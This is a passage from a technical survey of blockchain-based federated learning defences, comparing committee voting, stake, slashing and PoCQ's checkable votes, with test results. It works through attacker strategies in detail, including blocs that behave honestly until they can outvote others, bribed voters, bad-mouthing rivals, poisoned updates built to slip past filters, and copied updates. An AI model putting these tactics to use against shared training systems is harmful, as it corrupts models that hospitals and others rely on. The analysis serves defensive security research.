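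Another option is to require more than a simple majority. *Holdout SGD* (Azulay, Globerson and colleagues, 2020) draws a new committee at random each round and accepts an update only if at least a share 1 − f of its members vote for it. With f set to 40% and 200 seats, an update needs 120 votes, and the attackers will almost never have that many. But in nearly half of all draws they hold 81 seats or more, which leaves the honest members with at most 119 votes. The attackers can then withhold the votes that an honest update needs. They cannot block every honest update, because each member must vote for a fixed number of updates, but they can influence which ones are accepted.

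### Tests with dishonest voters

Li and colleagues tested BFLC on FEMNIST, a set of about 805,000 handwritten characters from 3,550 people, with 62 classes of digits and letters. They simulated 900 devices with unequal, non-IID data. Without attackers, BFLC reached 89.3% to 90.0% accuracy, compared with 90.0% to 90.4% for ordinary federated learning, so the committee lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

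In the attack test, 10% of the devices were active in each round, and a fifth of those, about 18 of 90 nodes, formed the next committee. Malicious nodes added random noise to their updates. Those on the committee also colluded by giving harmful updates scores of 90% to 100%. Li and colleagues report that BFLC withstood a much higher share of attackers than ordinary federated learning or the coordinate-wise median, but they present the results only as a chart.

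This supports the argument about an honest first committee but does not test the attack that defeats it. Nodes that send noise from the start earn poor scores from honest members, so few of them should get to vote. Their odds would have been much better if they had trained honestly until they held a majority. With 40% attackers among 90 nodes, a random committee of 18 has a dishonest majority about 11% of the time, and the probability of at least one such majority in ten independent draws is 68%.

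A later system, BSFL, faced a more direct voting attack. *Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (Sokhankhosh, Hassan and Rouhani, 2025) applied BFLC's committee to split learning, in which clients compute the first layers of a network and a server computes the rest. In the larger test, 36 nodes formed six groups, each with one server and five clients. The six servers formed the committee, and each scored the other five groups' models. The system then averaged the three models with the best median scores.

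Seventeen of the 36 nodes (47%) were malicious. They trained on poisoned data and, when they sat on the committee, voted for the worst updates. The task was to classify the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, and the researchers measured the loss on test data, where lower is better:

| System | Loss without attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Split learning | 0.456 | 0.981 |
| Split learning with averaging of the clients' models | 0.430 | 0.872 |
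| The same in six groups, without a committee | 0.296 | 1.010 |
| BSFL | 0.339 | 0.325 |

BSFL was unaffected, and its slightly lower loss under attack is probably noise. The result is surprising because the test did not meet the security conditions that Sokhankhosh and colleagues set. They require the number of selected models to be less than half the committee size, but the test selected three models with a committee of six. They also require at least four honest members, but a random draw of six from these 36 nodes contains three or more attackers about 61% of the time. Three attackers would control the median score of an honest server's model, because members don't score their own models and three of the five scores would come from attackers.

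This is probably because only the first committee was random. The system chose later members by score, and nodes with poisoned data tended to score badly. Sokhankhosh and colleagues do not report how often attackers held three or more seats, so it is hard to tell whether the committee resisted dishonest voting or contained few dishonest voters. As in the BFLC test, the attackers did not try to win seats by behaving well first.

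FedBlockParadox, the simulator from Digregorio and colleagues, compares committees with proof of work and proof of stake, but its preliminary tests do not settle whether committees are safer. The tests used 10% malicious nodes for added noise, 33% for backdoor poisoning and 45% for label flipping, in which attackers train on deliberately mislabelled examples. These attacks all corrupt data or updates, and none of the listed attacks makes a node cast a false vote, withhold a block or exclude an honest client. The published charts also combine runs with different settings, such as aggregation methods, so it is hard to attribute any difference to the consensus algorithm. The simulator is open source, so other researchers could add voting attacks to it.

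### Sizing the committee in advance: DICE

DICE chooses its committee parameters to keep the chance of adopting a poisoned result below a set limit. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, designed it for adapting large pretrained models, which are expensive to test. BFLC's members can honestly disagree because each uses private data. DICE's validators all use the same test data and the same rules of calculation, so their results should be identical, and a result that differs points to an error or a lie. (PoCQ, by Abed and colleagues, also lets nodes recompute one another's votes.) The checking works like this:

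1. A smart contract divides the work into a tree of small sub-tasks. At the bottom, a validator tests one client's update or a slice of it. Higher up, a validator merges the results of two sub-tasks.
2. Validators pick sub-tasks at random and submit hashes that commit them to their results before they reveal the full results, so that they cannot profit by copying.
3. If all submissions for a sub-task agree, the contract adopts the result. If they conflict, a random committee, weighted by stake, redoes the sub-task and everything below it, and then votes. The sub-task at the top of each tree always goes to a committee.
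4. The contract then gives a large group of validators a new random sample of sub-tasks to check, which nobody could have predicted.
5. Validators whose results contradict the committee's lose part of their stake.

Lin and colleagues prove that for any limit ε, suitable parameters keep the chance of adopting a poisoned result for any given sub-task below ε, if the validators reach consensus. One of the two kinds of failure the proof has to rule out is that no honest validator checks the sub-task, so nobody contradicts a false result. If m honest validators each sample s of S sub-tasks, the chance that all of them miss a particular one is (1 − s/S)^m.

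The other is that attackers win a committee vote. Let E be the expected number of votes on a committee. If honest validators hold more than two thirds of the stake, the attackers can expect fewer than E/3 votes but need more than E/2. The chance of this is at most e^(−E/30). The chance that the honest members fall short of the votes they need is at most e^(−E/48). To cover both cases, with up to R elections per sub-task, Lin and colleagues set

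E = ⌊48 · ln(4RS/ε)⌋ + 1.

The guarantee depends on the honest two thirds, so it does not cover the earlier examples with 40% attackers. Lin and colleagues also assume that the blockchain and file storage are reliable, the party requesting the model is honest, and there are enough validators with similar stakes. The theorem covers the checking of updates, not their quality, so honest validators will correctly accept a backdoored update if it does well enough on the test data.

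Security at this level requires many validators. For image tasks with 100 clients, there were up to 597 sub-tasks, and each validator had to do at least seven. Lin and colleagues used 1,173 validators to reduce ε to 1%. For the target of 10⁻¹² in their analysis, the same formula gives 7,029 validators. Because ε applies to each sub-task separately, adding up the risk over 597 sub-tasks gives no useful limit for a whole round at 1%, whereas at 10⁻¹² the total stays below one in a billion. The committees were also large. The 1,173 validators had equal stakes and shared an expected 891 votes, or about 0.76 each.

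In return, each validator does much less work. The minimum number of test models an honest validator had to load was 3.5% of the number under full checking for the image tasks and 6.0% for the language tasks. With 20% of clients and 20% of validators malicious, the finished models reached 96% to 99% of the accuracy or F1 score (a related measure) they achieved under ideal conditions, and the attackers earned no rewards. Some malicious validators gave passing scores to poisoned updates, so the test included false votes, though malicious validators were well below the one-third limit.

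Attackers can also provoke conflicts just to create work for honest validators. In a separate test without penalties, when 20% of validators were malicious, each honest validator carried out about 90% of the sub-tasks on average, up from between 6% and 11%. With penalties, the share stayed between 6% and 11%. But Lin and colleagues had programmed the attackers to cause conflicts only when it was profitable, so the penalties removed their reason to attack. A saboteur who wanted the training run to fail might accept the loss of stake, and could then slow down the checking even if no poisoned results were adopted.

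## Turning earned stake against the system: Biscotti, VBFL and FLock

In BFLC, a node's influence depends on how well its latest update scored. In Biscotti, VBFL and FLock, influence can build up over many rounds. Nodes earn or lose credit according to their work, and credit gives them committee seats in Biscotti, the right to write a block in VBFL and the means to keep voting in FLock. An attacker who trains honestly at first, as in the attack on BFLC, can build up credit too.

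### Biscotti: committee seats in proportion to stake

In Biscotti's tests, each client started with 10 units of stake and gained 5 more whenever its update entered the model or it served on a committee. To fill a committee, the nodes hash the latest block again and again. Each hash points to a spot on a ring where every client owns an arc proportional to its stake, and the owner of the spot gets the seat. Nobody can predict the hashes before the block exists, and dividing one's stake among several accounts doesn't bring more seats. A round then goes as follows:

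1. Each client without a committee seat computes an update and hides it under random noise from other clients, so that nobody can reconstruct its data. All clients commit to their noise before training starts, because a client that could choose its noise freely might use it to disguise a poisoned update.
2. Each member of a verification committee collects 70 of the masked updates, filters them with Multi-Krum and signs the ones it accepts.
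3. A second committee adds up the updates that a majority of verifiers signed, leaving out the noise, and publishes the new model in a block.

When set to tolerate 33 attackers among 70 updates, Multi-Krum scores each update by its distance from its 35 nearest neighbours and keeps the 37 with the lowest scores. This removes updates that point away from the majority, such as those from clients with mislabelled data. *Biscotti* acknowledges that the filter can also reject honest clients whose data are unusual. The paper's tests did not include backdoors or attacks tailored to the filter.

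The designers assume that attackers hold at most 30% of the stake. In the main test, 30 of 100 clients labelled images of 1s as 7s. They also approved one another's updates when they sat on the verification committee, so this experiment did include dishonest voting. The chance of an attacker majority on the committee is calculated as for BFLC, except that each seat is drawn separately in proportion to stake. For the three-member committee in the test, it is at most 22% per round. The model learned more slowly than in a run without attackers but ended up about as good, because the attackers earned little and the honest share of the stake rose from 70% to 87%. With 26 members, the chance is at most 0.9%, and in a second test, with 200 clients, the model needed no more rounds than ordinary federated learning without attackers.

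The protection weakens quickly above the 30% limit. The same committee of 26 has a dishonest majority in up to 11% of rounds if attackers hold 40% of the stake, and in up to 24% if they hold 45%. The attackers in the tests could hardly have reached such shares, because they sent poisoned updates from the first round.

### VBFL: the most-rewarded miner writes the block

*Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (Chen, Asif and colleagues, 2021) uses stake differently. Its system, VBFL, randomly assigns each device the role of worker, validator or miner for the round. Workers train, validators judge the updates, and miners gather the votes into blocks and compete on past rewards.

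In the original plan, a validator would compare the accuracy of the worker's updated model with that of the global model before the update, and vote against any update that caused a steep drop. This failed because honest updates caused steep drops too, since a model that has just trained on one device's data does worse than an average of many devices' models. In the revised version, the validator first trains the global model on its own data for one pass, then votes against the update if the worker's model scores more than 8 percentage points lower than the validator's.

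The miners count the votes, and an update enters the model if it has at least as many votes for it as against it. Devices blacklist a worker whose updates fail in six consecutive rounds. A worker whose update is accepted earns one unit of stake per training example per pass. Validators and miners earn one unit for each signature they check, and validators earn another for each vote. Every miner then proposes a block, and the devices adopt the one from the miner that has accumulated the most rewards.

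The test split the MNIST digits equally among 20 devices, with 12 workers, five validators and three miners in each round. Three devices (15%) were malicious and added strong random noise to their updates. Ordinary federated learning fell to about 12% accuracy, little better than guessing among ten digits. VBFL reached 87%, about 10 points below a run without attackers. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the model never properly learning the training data on the malicious devices.

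Validators voted honestly in most of these runs. In one variant, the malicious devices reversed their votes whenever they were validators, and accuracy hardly changed. But the three attackers could outvote the two honest validators only if all three were validators in the same round, which happens in about 0.9% of random draws. None of them would then be a worker, so they would have no poisoned update to admit. By themselves, they could at most reject a round of honest work. Malicious miners did not misbehave in any of the runs.

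The threshold of 8 points is another weakness. Chen and colleagues chose it from logs of a run in which they knew which devices were malicious, and every device tested updates on the same 10,000 images. *Robust softmax aggregation on blockchain based federated learning with convergence guarantee* (2023) criticises the fixed threshold, the single dataset and model, and the use of only IID data. When Abed and colleagues retested VBFL on medical images in 2026, it rejected 40% of honest updates with IID data and no attackers.

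### FLock: voters and proposers put tokens at risk

VBFL pays a validator for each vote, right or wrong. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Malicious Behaviors in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, make a losing vote expensive. Several of them worked at FLock.io, a company that also funded the research. Every client starts with the same number of tokens, and a round has four steps:

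1. The system randomly selects some clients as proposers. They pay a deposit, train the model and submit their updates.
2. A smart contract averages the updates into a candidate model.
3. Other randomly selected clients, the voters, also pay a deposit. Each tests the candidate on its own private data and votes to accept it unless its score has fallen by more than 5% since the previous round.
4. The majority wins. Voters in the minority forfeit their deposits to the voters in the majority, which is the slashing. If the candidate fails, all its proposers lose their deposits to a pool, which goes to the proposers of the next accepted model.

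A client that can no longer afford a deposit has to leave permanently. Every voter here has one vote regardless of how many tokens it holds, but tokens determine who can keep voting.

Dong and colleagues tested the design with 50 clients, with five proposing and 45 voting in each round. The tasks were to predict loan defaults from IID data and to recognise ten diseases in non-IID chest X-rays. The X-ray score is the average probability that the model ranks an image with the disease above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

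| Malicious clients | Loans, no defence | Loans, with voting | X-rays, no defence | X-rays, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | – | 0.695 | – |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

These are good results against bad updates, but the malicious clients in these tests always voted honestly. They cast false votes only in a separate simulation of token balances, where all proposers were honest and the malicious clients ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds. Dong and colleagues concluded that rational attackers would not cast false votes and left such votes out of the performance tests.

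A bloc of liars with 40% of the clients would fill 18 of the 45 voters' places on average, five short of the 23 votes needed for a majority. It would win if five of the 27 honest voters misjudged the candidate, which is plausible when each voter tests on different data. Attackers could also try to stay within the 5% tolerance. If each accepted model becomes the new standard for comparison, ten successive drops of just under 5% would reduce the score by about 40% without giving an honest voter a reason to object.

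### Behaving well until the vote is winnable

Biscotti, VBFL and FLock are all exposed to the same attack as BFLC. One party's clients train honestly until they have enough combined stake to win a vote, then vote together to admit harmful updates and strip honest opponents of their influence. The Biscotti paper acknowledges that a client could gain stake by posing as honest and then attack the system. None of the experiments on the three designs tested an attack of this kind.

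In Biscotti, the attacker may earn stake faster than honest clients. Multi-Krum favours updates with close neighbours, and one party can easily make its clients send nearly identical, harmless updates. If a group of 30 of the 100 clients does this, about 21 of the 70 updates a verifier collects will come from the group. Each of these has 20 near-copies among the 35 neighbours that count towards its score, so Multi-Krum should accept all 21, leaving 16 places for the other 49. With 35 updates per block, the group would earn about 100 units of stake per round and everyone else about 75. Starting from 300 of the 1,000 units, it would pass the 30% limit in the first round and hold half of the stake after 16 rounds. This is a rough upper estimate because it ignores committee rewards and the masking noise, which would make the copies harder to tell from other updates.

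In VBFL, an attacker can gain stake more quickly by overstating its work. A worker in the MNIST test held 3,000 images and trained for five passes, so each accepted update earned 15,000 units of stake, whereas a validator earned about 24 for a full round. VBFL doesn't verify the number of images or passes, so a device that claims ten times as much data collects ten times the stake. If the three attackers had the most stake, at least one would be a miner in about 40% of rounds, and its block would win. That miner could then leave votes out of the block. An update with three votes for and two against would fail if the miner omitted two of the favourable votes, and the other devices might attribute the omission to a slow connection.

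Expelling honest workers from VBFL is harder because the system draws new validators every round. Even a bloc with eight of the 20 devices would outvote the honest validators six times in a row only about 0.1% of the time.

FLock's slashing makes expulsion easier once a bloc has more than half of the votes. Suppose nine clients with 15 tokens each vote in every round, and the deposit is 5 tokens. Four of them form a bloc that votes against sound models. In round 1 they lose five votes to four, so they forfeit 20 tokens in total and each honest voter receives 4. Before round 2, the bloc recruits one honest voter, perhaps with a bribe.

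| After round | Bloc's share of the vote | Each original bloc member | The recruit | Each remaining honest voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 4 of 9 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 5 of 9 | 14 | 23 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 of 9 | 18 | 27 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 of 9 | 22 | 31 | 4 |

In round 5 the honest voters cannot pay the deposit and have to leave, so only the bloc can vote. Without the recruit, the original four members would have lost their last tokens in round 3. The rule and both sides' behaviour are the same in either case, and a single vote determines which side the penalties remove. A careful bloc would avoid the loss in round 1 by voting honestly until it had the fifth vote.

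The same thing could happen at the scale of Dong and colleagues' test. A bloc of 24 of the 50 clients is still a minority, as their assumptions require. But it has a majority of at least 23 of the 45 votes when no more than one of its members is among the five proposers, which happens in about 20% of rounds. In the X-ray test, clients started with 64 tokens and the deposit was 32, so an honest client who lost two votes would be unable to pay for a third. The bloc would have a voting majority twice in about ten rounds on average. It could also reject honest proposers' candidates and collect their deposits later, by approving a model when its own members are the proposers.

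Dong and colleagues' proof that lying doesn't pay assumes that malicious clients do not collude. Let γ be the deposit and r the share of liars among the voters. Each liar loses γ if r is below one half and gains γ(1 − r)/r if it is above. The proof treats every value of r from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average return of

−0.5γ + (ln 2 − 0.5)γ ≈ −0.5γ + 0.193γ = −0.307γ.

A bloc can do better than this average by lying only when it has a majority and voting honestly otherwise, because it knows how many of its members are voting and how many votes there are in total. This removes the loss of 0.5γ and keeps the gain of 0.193γ. Dong and colleagues say that a colluding group would behave just like the single client in their proof, but they don't give the argument for this step, and a single client, unlike a group, can't wait until it has a majority.

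### When the corrupted model is worth more than the stake

Nakamoto argued that a majority miner would not undermine the value of its own coins, and these designs rely on a similar argument. Biscotti's designers expect large holders to stay honest because they keep earning stake and receive money for it when training ends. Lin and colleagues build on the same idea in DICE, which locks up validators' stakes and rewards so that the largest holders have the most to lose.

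As with the Goldfinger attack, this deterrent fails if the attacker gains more from the corrupted model than it loses in stake. Suppose a fraud ring helps train a loan-default model and holds tokens worth $50,000. If it can make the finished model approve 20 false applications for $10,000 each, it nets $150,000 even if it loses every token.

Dong and colleagues define malicious clients as those that want to make the model worse, but in their proof they count only tokens and assign no value to the damage. Liars win half the time under the average used in the proof, so lying benefits an attacker if a successful vote is worth more than about 0.61γ to it, apart from any tokens it wins.

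The loss of stake is also uncertain. A bloc that controls the vote collects penalties instead of paying them, and in Biscotti's tests stake could only grow. If the attacker plants a backdoor, the tokens may keep their value until someone discovers it. The incentive to stay honest weakens towards the end of a run, when an attacker has the most stake and the least left to earn. Honest clients would then have few rounds left to train away the damage.

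More recent designs adjust voting power according to behaviour and impose higher penalties. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) reports a test in which 30% of the network was Sybil identities. Voting weighted by reputation reached the right verdict on candidate models 84.2% of the time, compared with 47.6% when votes were weighted by a fixed initial stake. Updating voting power as evidence comes in therefore helps, although a patient attacker can earn reputation in the same way as stake.

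*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) describes a system in which checking nodes detect a dishonest update at least half the time and confiscate some of the sender's stake. An attacker with 100 tokens who was caught half the time and lost 10 tokens each time would last about 20 dishonest rounds, which might be enough to damage the model. The protection against collusion assumes that honest participants hold more than two thirds of the stake behind the checking committee.

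## False votes against honest participants: PoCQ

In FLock, a bloc needed a majority of the votes to expel its opponents. Where influence depends on reputation, a smaller group can do lasting damage through bad-mouthing, or voting falsely against valid updates. Each false vote also lowers the reputation of the participant that sent the update, so its later contributions count for less. A hospital could do this to a competitor in the same training run without sending a poisoned update.

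Bad-mouthing can affect any network whose members rate one another. *Trust Attacks and Defense in the Social Internet of Things* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) simulated seven attacks on 100 devices that deal only with partners they trust. Bad-mouthing was among the fastest and most damaging, and the share of successful transactions fell to its lowest point within about 20 time steps. It was also among the quickest to be exposed, because the simulated network flagged devices that gave too many negative ratings. A validator that lies about a single rival would be much harder to spot this way.

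### Why nobody can check a vote based on private data

Suppose a validator votes against an update, reporting that it scored 61% on the validator's own images, well below the expected 74%. Other nodes can't check the figure without those images, and a hospital acting as a validator usually can't release them. VBFL and LBFL (Lightweight Blockchained Federated Learning) both have this problem. In LBFL, committee validators retrain each update for one pass on their own data before judging it. LBFL also gives credit for the size of a worker's dataset and the number of passes the worker made, which nobody can verify either.

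As in BFLC, an honest validator with unusual data can vote against an honest participant by mistake. Abed and colleagues measured how often this happens in VBFL and LBFL, using a permissive threshold for both. With non-IID data and no attackers, VBFL excluded 10% of honest updates and LBFL excluded 81%. At LBFL's rate, a lying validator would be hard to distinguish from honest ones.

One response to false votes is to penalise validators who disagree with the final result, as FLock does. An early version of PoCQ (Proof of Contribution Quality) also did this, with votes weighted by reputation. Suppose three honest validators with a reputation of 0.5 each approve an update, and two dishonest validators with 0.9 each reject it. The weighted score is (1.5 − 1.8)/3.3, or about −0.09, so the update fails and the honest validators lose reputation.

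Another option is to choose validators by their record. *FedBlock* (2024) describes a test on CIFAR-10 in which 10% to 30% of the verifiers gave random or reversed scores while other attackers tried to plant a backdoor. The defence against the backdoor got worse when anyone could be a verifier, but not when the system chose only clients with a trust score above one half. But as with stake, a patient attacker can earn a good score before attacking.

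### How PoCQ makes a vote checkable

The current version of PoCQ replaces the private accuracy test with calculations on the updates themselves. A round goes as follows:

1. Each node trains the model and publishes a signed commitment before it reveals its update. The commitment contains a hash of the update and its norm profile, a list of four numbers that give the size of the change in each of the network's four weight matrices.
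2. The protocol assigns each node a committee of four to six peers, and the assignments are public.
3. The node reveals its full update to its committee, whose members can check it against the commitment.
4. Each member runs a magnitude test and a direction test, comparing the update with others it already holds.
5. The member signs and publishes its vote together with the values behind it.
6. Other nodes recompute what they can from the public record. A vote that contradicts its own published values, or the ledger, is proof of misconduct.
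7. Accepted updates enter an average weighted by their senders' reputations.

The norm ‖Δ‖ of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For each weight matrix l, the magnitude test divides the update's norm by the median norm of the reference updates:

ρₗ = ‖Δₗ‖ / median ‖Δₗ‖ of the reference updates.

An update fails if at least two of the four ratios are below 0.1 or above 2.5. The direction test calculates the cosine of the angle between the whole update Δ and a reference direction m, which represents the median of the peers' updates:

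cos(Δ, m) = (Δ · m) / (‖Δ‖ ‖m‖).

The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. An update fails if its cosine is below −0.1. The threshold is slightly negative so that a node with unusual data doesn't fail just because its update is unrelated to the others.

Suppose a dishonest validator wants to exclude this update from a rival:

| Weight matrix | Norm of the rival's update | Median of the reference updates | Ratio |
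|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 5.0 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

Only the third ratio is outside the permitted range, so the update passes. If the validator publishes these numbers and votes that the update failed on magnitude, anyone can see that the vote is false. The validator might instead claim that the median for the first matrix was 0.5, which would raise that ratio to 2.6 and produce a second failure. But the norm profiles are on the ledger, signed by their owners, so any honest node can calculate that the median was 1.0 and prove the claim false, however many validators support it.

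The direction test is harder to audit because a cosine depends on every parameter and the ledger holds only hashes and norm profiles. Abed and colleagues therefore say only that any node can recompute the magnitude part of a vote. If a voter falsely claimed that an update failed the direction test, peers who hold the same updates could contradict the claim, but the rest of the network could not.

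Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could close this gap. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes an aggregator that excludes updates with a low cosine similarity to the sum of all updates, then publishes a proof that it followed the rule and left out no signed submission. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing any update. At the scale tested, producing and checking the proofs took minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for PoCQ's checks. The proof also hides which updates failed, so it is harder for attackers to learn how close they can get to the threshold than it is under PoCQ, which makes that information public.

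Similar proofs can cover accuracy scores. In a design from *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), each client proves that it calculated its model's score correctly, so the server doesn't have to repeat the test. If validators in VBFL did the same, they could no longer invent a score, but they could still choose misleading test images.

### Nine false voters among 20

Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colon tissue in nine classes. Twenty nodes trained for 50 rounds, and the reported accuracy is the average over the last ten. In the non-IID runs, each node had a different, randomly drawn mixture of tissue types.

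In the bad-mouthing test, three, six or nine of the 20 nodes voted against every update assigned to them. PoCQ removed all of these attackers and no honest nodes in each case. Accuracy was 76.7%, 76.8% and 75.8% respectively, compared with 77.6% without attackers. Nine attackers are just short of a majority, but their number matters little here because each removal depends on the lying node's own signed values rather than on a vote.

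These liars were easy to catch because they rejected everything regardless of the numbers. The experiment does not show what would happen if they blamed the direction test or lied about only a few rivals.

A harder test combined six bad-mouthers with four nodes that sent poisoned updates designed to look normal. PoCQ removed all six bad-mouthers but none of the poisoners, and it suspended four honest nodes by mistake. Removing false voters can make the remaining attackers stronger. In this test, the poisoners went from four of 20 nodes to four of the ten still active, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

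### How well the tests find poisoned updates

The main experiments used four attackers among the 20 nodes and five kinds of poisoning. In the two blind attacks, the attacker uses only its own update and either adds random (Gaussian) noise to it or reverses the sign of every value, which reverses the update's direction without changing its norm. In the other three, LIE, Min-Max and Fang, the attacker sees all the honest updates of the round and designs its own to get past the defence. LIE, for example, shifts the honest average by an amount that stays within the range of most honest updates. A real attacker in PoCQ would see fewer updates, so these tests are stricter than the protocol requires.

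| Attack | Poisoned updates excluded by PoCQ, non-IID | Poisoned updates excluded by PoCQ, IID | Accuracy with PoCQ, non-IID | Accuracy without a defence, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93% | 100% | 76.8% | 74.7% |
| Sign flipping | 91% | 77% | 77.2% | 67.9% |
| Fang | 8% | 20% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Min-Max | 5% | 6% | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| LIE | 0% | 2% | 76.7% | 77.0% |

PoCQ catches most blind attacks but misses nearly all informed ones. In the non-IID runs, LIE updates had an average cosine of 0.69 with the reference direction, compared with 0.23 for honest updates, so no threshold for this test could have screened out the poisoned updates while accepting the honest ones. Four attackers using these methods did little harm, and under LIE and Fang the model performed slightly better with no defence. Abed and colleagues expect the harm to increase with the number of attackers.

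PoCQ's main advantage is that it excludes few honest updates. Precision in the next table is the share of excluded updates that really were poisoned:

| Average over five attacks | PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-IID: poisoned updates excluded | 39% | 29% | 58% |
| Non-IID: honest updates excluded | 1.1% | 7.7% | 76.5% |
| Non-IID: precision | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| IID: poisoned updates excluded | 41% | 34% | 62% |
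| IID: honest updates excluded | 0.2% | 35.7% | 45.6% |
| IID: precision | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Since a fifth of the nodes were attackers, excluding updates at random would give a precision of about 0.2. VBFL with IID data and LBFL with non-IID data had slightly lower precision than that. VBFL missed every noisy update in the IID runs because its validators retrain a model before testing it, and one pass on representative data undid the damage. But against Min-Max with IID data, VBFL excluded 83% of the poisoned updates, compared with 6% for PoCQ, and its model was 1.6 points more accurate.

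The differences in final accuracy are small. Averaged over the five attacks and the run without attackers, PoCQ reached 76.8% with non-IID data, VBFL 76.1% and LBFL 71.0%. With IID data, all three were within about half a point of one another. The early version of PoCQ reported a 34-point lead over VBFL in its most extreme non-IID test on PathMNIST, and that PoCQ caught every attacker. The attackers in that version only added noise, at 250 times the scale used in the later experiments.

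Even the remaining 0.7-point lead over VBFL may not be meaningful. In a separate series with weaker noise, PoCQ caught only 2% of the poisoned updates at the lowest noise setting, and accuracy was 74.7%, about three points below the run without attackers. Abed and colleagues conclude that noise too weak to detect does no significant harm. If so, the three-point drop must have another cause, such as chance variation between runs, and variation of that size would be several times larger than the lead over VBFL.

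The difference in speed is clearer. Validation took 125 milliseconds per validator per round in PoCQ, 253 in LBFL and 1,530 in VBFL. But PoCQ checks more signatures than LBFL, so the full protocols took nearly the same time, 296 milliseconds for PoCQ and 308 for LBFL. Training took about 3.6 seconds, so PoCQ lengthened a round by about 8% and VBFL by about 45%.

### When attackers move the reference

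Both of PoCQ's tests compare an update with the median of its peers' updates. As with median aggregation, attackers who outnumber honest nodes in the comparison therefore control the median. If most of the updates being compared have reversed signs, the direction test rejects the honest ones.

Abed and colleagues increased the number of sign-flipping attackers to find out where this happens. With eight attackers among 20 nodes, PoCQ still reached 77.6% accuracy, although it excluded 11% of honest updates. With ten attackers, it excluded 96% of honest updates, and accuracy fell to 13.2%. VBFL and LBFL also failed at ten attackers.

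PoCQ withstood eight attackers, which is better than its committee size would suggest, since the random committee of five in the BFLC example had a dishonest majority about 30% of the time. PoCQ probably does better because it excludes nodes rejected in one round from the next round's reference. A larger committee didn't help against ten attackers, because half the population it was drawn from was still dishonest. But PoCQ withstood 11 nodes that added independent noise, with accuracy at 73.1%, because their updates did not point in a common direction.

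A trusted set of test data would give the validators a reference that attackers cannot outvote, but someone would have to supply it. In a hospital network this would mean releasing labelled patient records and trusting whoever chose them.

### Why only proof leads to expulsion

A failed magnitude or direction test is weak evidence of bad intent, because the node may be a hospital with unusual patients rather than an attacker. PoCQ therefore treats failed tests and false votes differently. Every node starts with a reputation of 0.5, which changes gradually with its results after the first five rounds. If its reputation falls below 0.1, PoCQ suspends the node for five rounds, then for ten after a second offence and 20 after a third. It permanently removes a node only for misconduct that can be proved from the ledger, such as a vote that does not match its own numbers.

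Over the five attacks with non-IID data, PoCQ suspended four of 80 honest participants and eight of 20 attackers. VBFL and LBFL each excluded 12 attackers, but VBFL also excluded 25 honest participants and LBFL excluded 42. Abed and colleagues consider PoCQ's lower detection rate acceptable because an attacker that escapes suspension still has to pass the tests in every round, whereas excluding a hospital removes its data from training. This argument holds for blind attacks, but the tests offer little protection against informed attacks, which pass them anyway.

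Temporary suspension also leaves room for attackers who misbehave only some of the time. *Attacks against Federated Learning Defense Systems and their Mitigation* (Lewis, Varadharajan and Noman, 2023) showed that attackers who alternate between honest and harmful behaviour can deceive several well-known defences. PoCQ suspends repeat offenders for longer, which should make this harder, but its published tests do not include such an attacker.

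### Replayed and copied updates

Free-riders join a training run to get the finished model or the rewards without doing the training. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, describe the simplest method, which is to send the global model back unchanged. A server can detect this easily, so they also studied free-riders that disguise the unchanged model with random variations. Other free-riders replay an old update or copy someone else's.

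The harm from copied updates differed between two tests. *When Federated Learning Meets Blockchain* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a network in which six of 20 clients copied others' updates and added noise to hide the copying. Accuracy fell by 22.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 19.6% on CIFAR-10. In PoCQ's test, four of 20 nodes sent slightly altered copies, and accuracy was 77.2%, almost the same as without attackers. Abed and colleagues attribute this to the copies staying close to the honest originals.

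PoCQ can prove exact copying because a copied update has the same hash as one already on the ledger. It removed all four free-riders that replayed their own old updates unchanged, and all four that copied a neighbour exactly. But changing a single parameter changes the hash. When four free-riders made small changes to their replays, PoCQ caught two, whose updates were too small to have come from real training, and missed the other two. It caught none of the four that altered a neighbour's current update.

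Having participants commit to their updates before disclosing them should make it hard to copy a stranger's current update, since the copier would have to see it before committing. But accomplices can share an update before they commit. A party with five accounts could train once, alter the result slightly for each account, and build up five reputations.

Ma and colleagues' defence can detect altered copies. Each client adds a secret random sequence, or watermark, to its update before sending it, then checks whether the sequence appears in anyone else's update. The watermark remains detectable even if a copier adds noise. Depending on the watermark's strength, the method caught between 92.5% and 99.9% of copiers. The client then publishes the sequence so that others can repeat the check. Unless clients commit to their sequences in advance, however, a dishonest client could construct a matching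 sequence after seeing a rival's update and accuse the rival of copying. The watermark also can't expose accomplices who share an update willingly, because none of them would report the others. To catch them, the system would need evidence that each account had done its own training.

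## Winning control with false claims of training: proof-of-learning and proof-of-training designs

In some systems, a node earns the right to write the next block or combine the updates by showing that it has done the training or produced the most accurate model. An attacker can then gain control by falsely claiming to have done the training or by overstating its model's accuracy.

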